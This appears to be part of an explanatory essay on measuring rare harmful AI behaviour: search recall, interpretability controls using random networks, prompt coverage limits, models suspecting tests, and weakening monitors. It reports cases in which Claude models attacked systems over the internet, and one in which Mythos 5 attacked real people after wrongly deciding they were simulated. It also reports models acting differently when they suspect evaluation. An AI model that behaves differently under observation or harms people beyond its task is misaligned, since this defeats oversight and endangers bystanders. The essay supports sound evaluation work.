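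This is a sensible way to look for serious cases, but it gives little evidence of how many the search would miss. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. The four also came from tests built by a single outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike. Anthropic could also have reviewed a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but that would have added little for such rare events. Even if a sample of 30,000 contained no incidents, the 95% upper limit would be about 47,000 incidents among the 472 million. The better argument for the search is that a model can hardly attack a system over the internet without an address appearing somewhere in its transcript.

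### Counting an untrained network

Double sampling corrects the quick judge's answers to match the careful judge's, but it can't help if both judges answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. For example, people who count interpretable latents usually want to know what a network has learned, but a latent can be easy to explain without reflecting anything the network learned.

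Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting networks, and drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the latent.

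The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual representation, so the same word had a different representation every time. The scores then fell almost to chance.

Many of the explanations for the random networks were reasonable. One latent was active on the word "small", and its explanation mentioned adjectives describing size. Random weights can produce such a latent because they still treat a word the same way each time it occurs. The judge may be right that the latent is interpretable, even though training did not produce it.

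Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, while in the random ones the latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had latents that were both active on many different tokens and accurately explained. The study shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learning, but it covers only one family of models and doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

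The same problem affects other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. The standard analysis found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested so many places without correcting for chance.

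To guard against such results in neural networks, Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to B random networks and calculating

p-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 20 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.

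With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. The negative result for film reviews is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since the later layers beat the random average by a wider margin.

A count of latents could include a similar control, though nobody appears to have published a design that combines an untrained network with a random-sample count. In a hypothetical design, the researcher randomises the network's weights, trains an SAE on it with the same settings, and draws 1,600 latents from each dictionary. She shuffles the latents together so that the judge doesn't know which network each came from. Suppose the judge finds 960 interpretable latents from the trained network and 800 from the random one. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

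She shouldn't conclude that only 10% of the trained network's latents reflect learning, because the network may also have learned to use simple word latents. She would do better to count only latents that meet a stricter standard, such as having an accurate explanation and being active on at least three unrelated words. If 400 latents from the trained network and 20 from the random one meet this standard, chance and architecture can explain only a small part of the count. She should also repeat the control with several random networks, because one might be unusual.

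### Requests that no test includes

A random sample of test prompts supports conclusions about a model's behaviour only on the collection the sample came from. Suppose a tester has 500 prompts about chemistry and 500 about everyday matters, and the model gives dangerous answers to ten of the chemistry prompts and none of the others. The overall rate is 1%. If chemistry makes up only 0.1% of real requests, she can reweight the two groups and get a rate of 2 in 100,000. But this assumes that her chemistry prompts are like the ones real users write, and she can't check that from her prompts alone.

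She also has to allow for requests that are unlike anything in her collection. If the collection represents a share c of real requests, and the rate of dangerous answers among these is r, the overall rate can be anywhere between

c × r and c × r + (1 − c).

Even if the collection covers 99.9% of requests (c = 99.9%) and the model never answers any of those dangerously, the overall rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Taking more samples from the collection cannot lower that limit. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million requests, a tester therefore needs either coverage above 99.9999% or an argument that the missing requests are no more likely to trigger the behaviour than the covered ones.

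Anthropic's first search for break-ins used an incomplete list of transcripts. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the list left out a set in which Claude also had access. The fourth incident was in that set, so even a perfect review of all 141,000 would have missed it.

### Models that suspect a test

Even if prompts are drawn at random from real conversations, which could solve the coverage problem, the measured rate can still be wrong because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may have considered this possibility without believing it or acting on it.

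According to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of test transcripts for the same model, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

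Testing can understate or overstate how often a model is harmful in real use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never in real use. If it is harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs where it does not suspect a test, and never otherwise, the measured rate will be 1 in 25,000 and the real rate will be 25 times higher. If it is harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs where it does suspect a test, and never otherwise, the measured rate will be about 1 in 1,040 and the real rate will be zero.

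The second case can be harmful, because a model can be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

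A tester can't measure how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour by comparing the runs in which the model was suspicious with the rest, because the two groups may contain different kinds of task. She could add the note "This is a test" to a random half of the prompts. The difference in behaviour between the halves would be an unbiased estimate of the note's effect. But if the model already suspects a test in nearly every run, the note may change little, and she still won't know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

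The most direct check is to draw a random sample of real conversations after release. The count still depends on a judge, and for models that carry out long tasks the judge is often another model that monitors their actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. A monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of bad behaviour in the next model than in the current one, and a developer who doesn't measure that share again could mistake a less effective monitor for a safer model.
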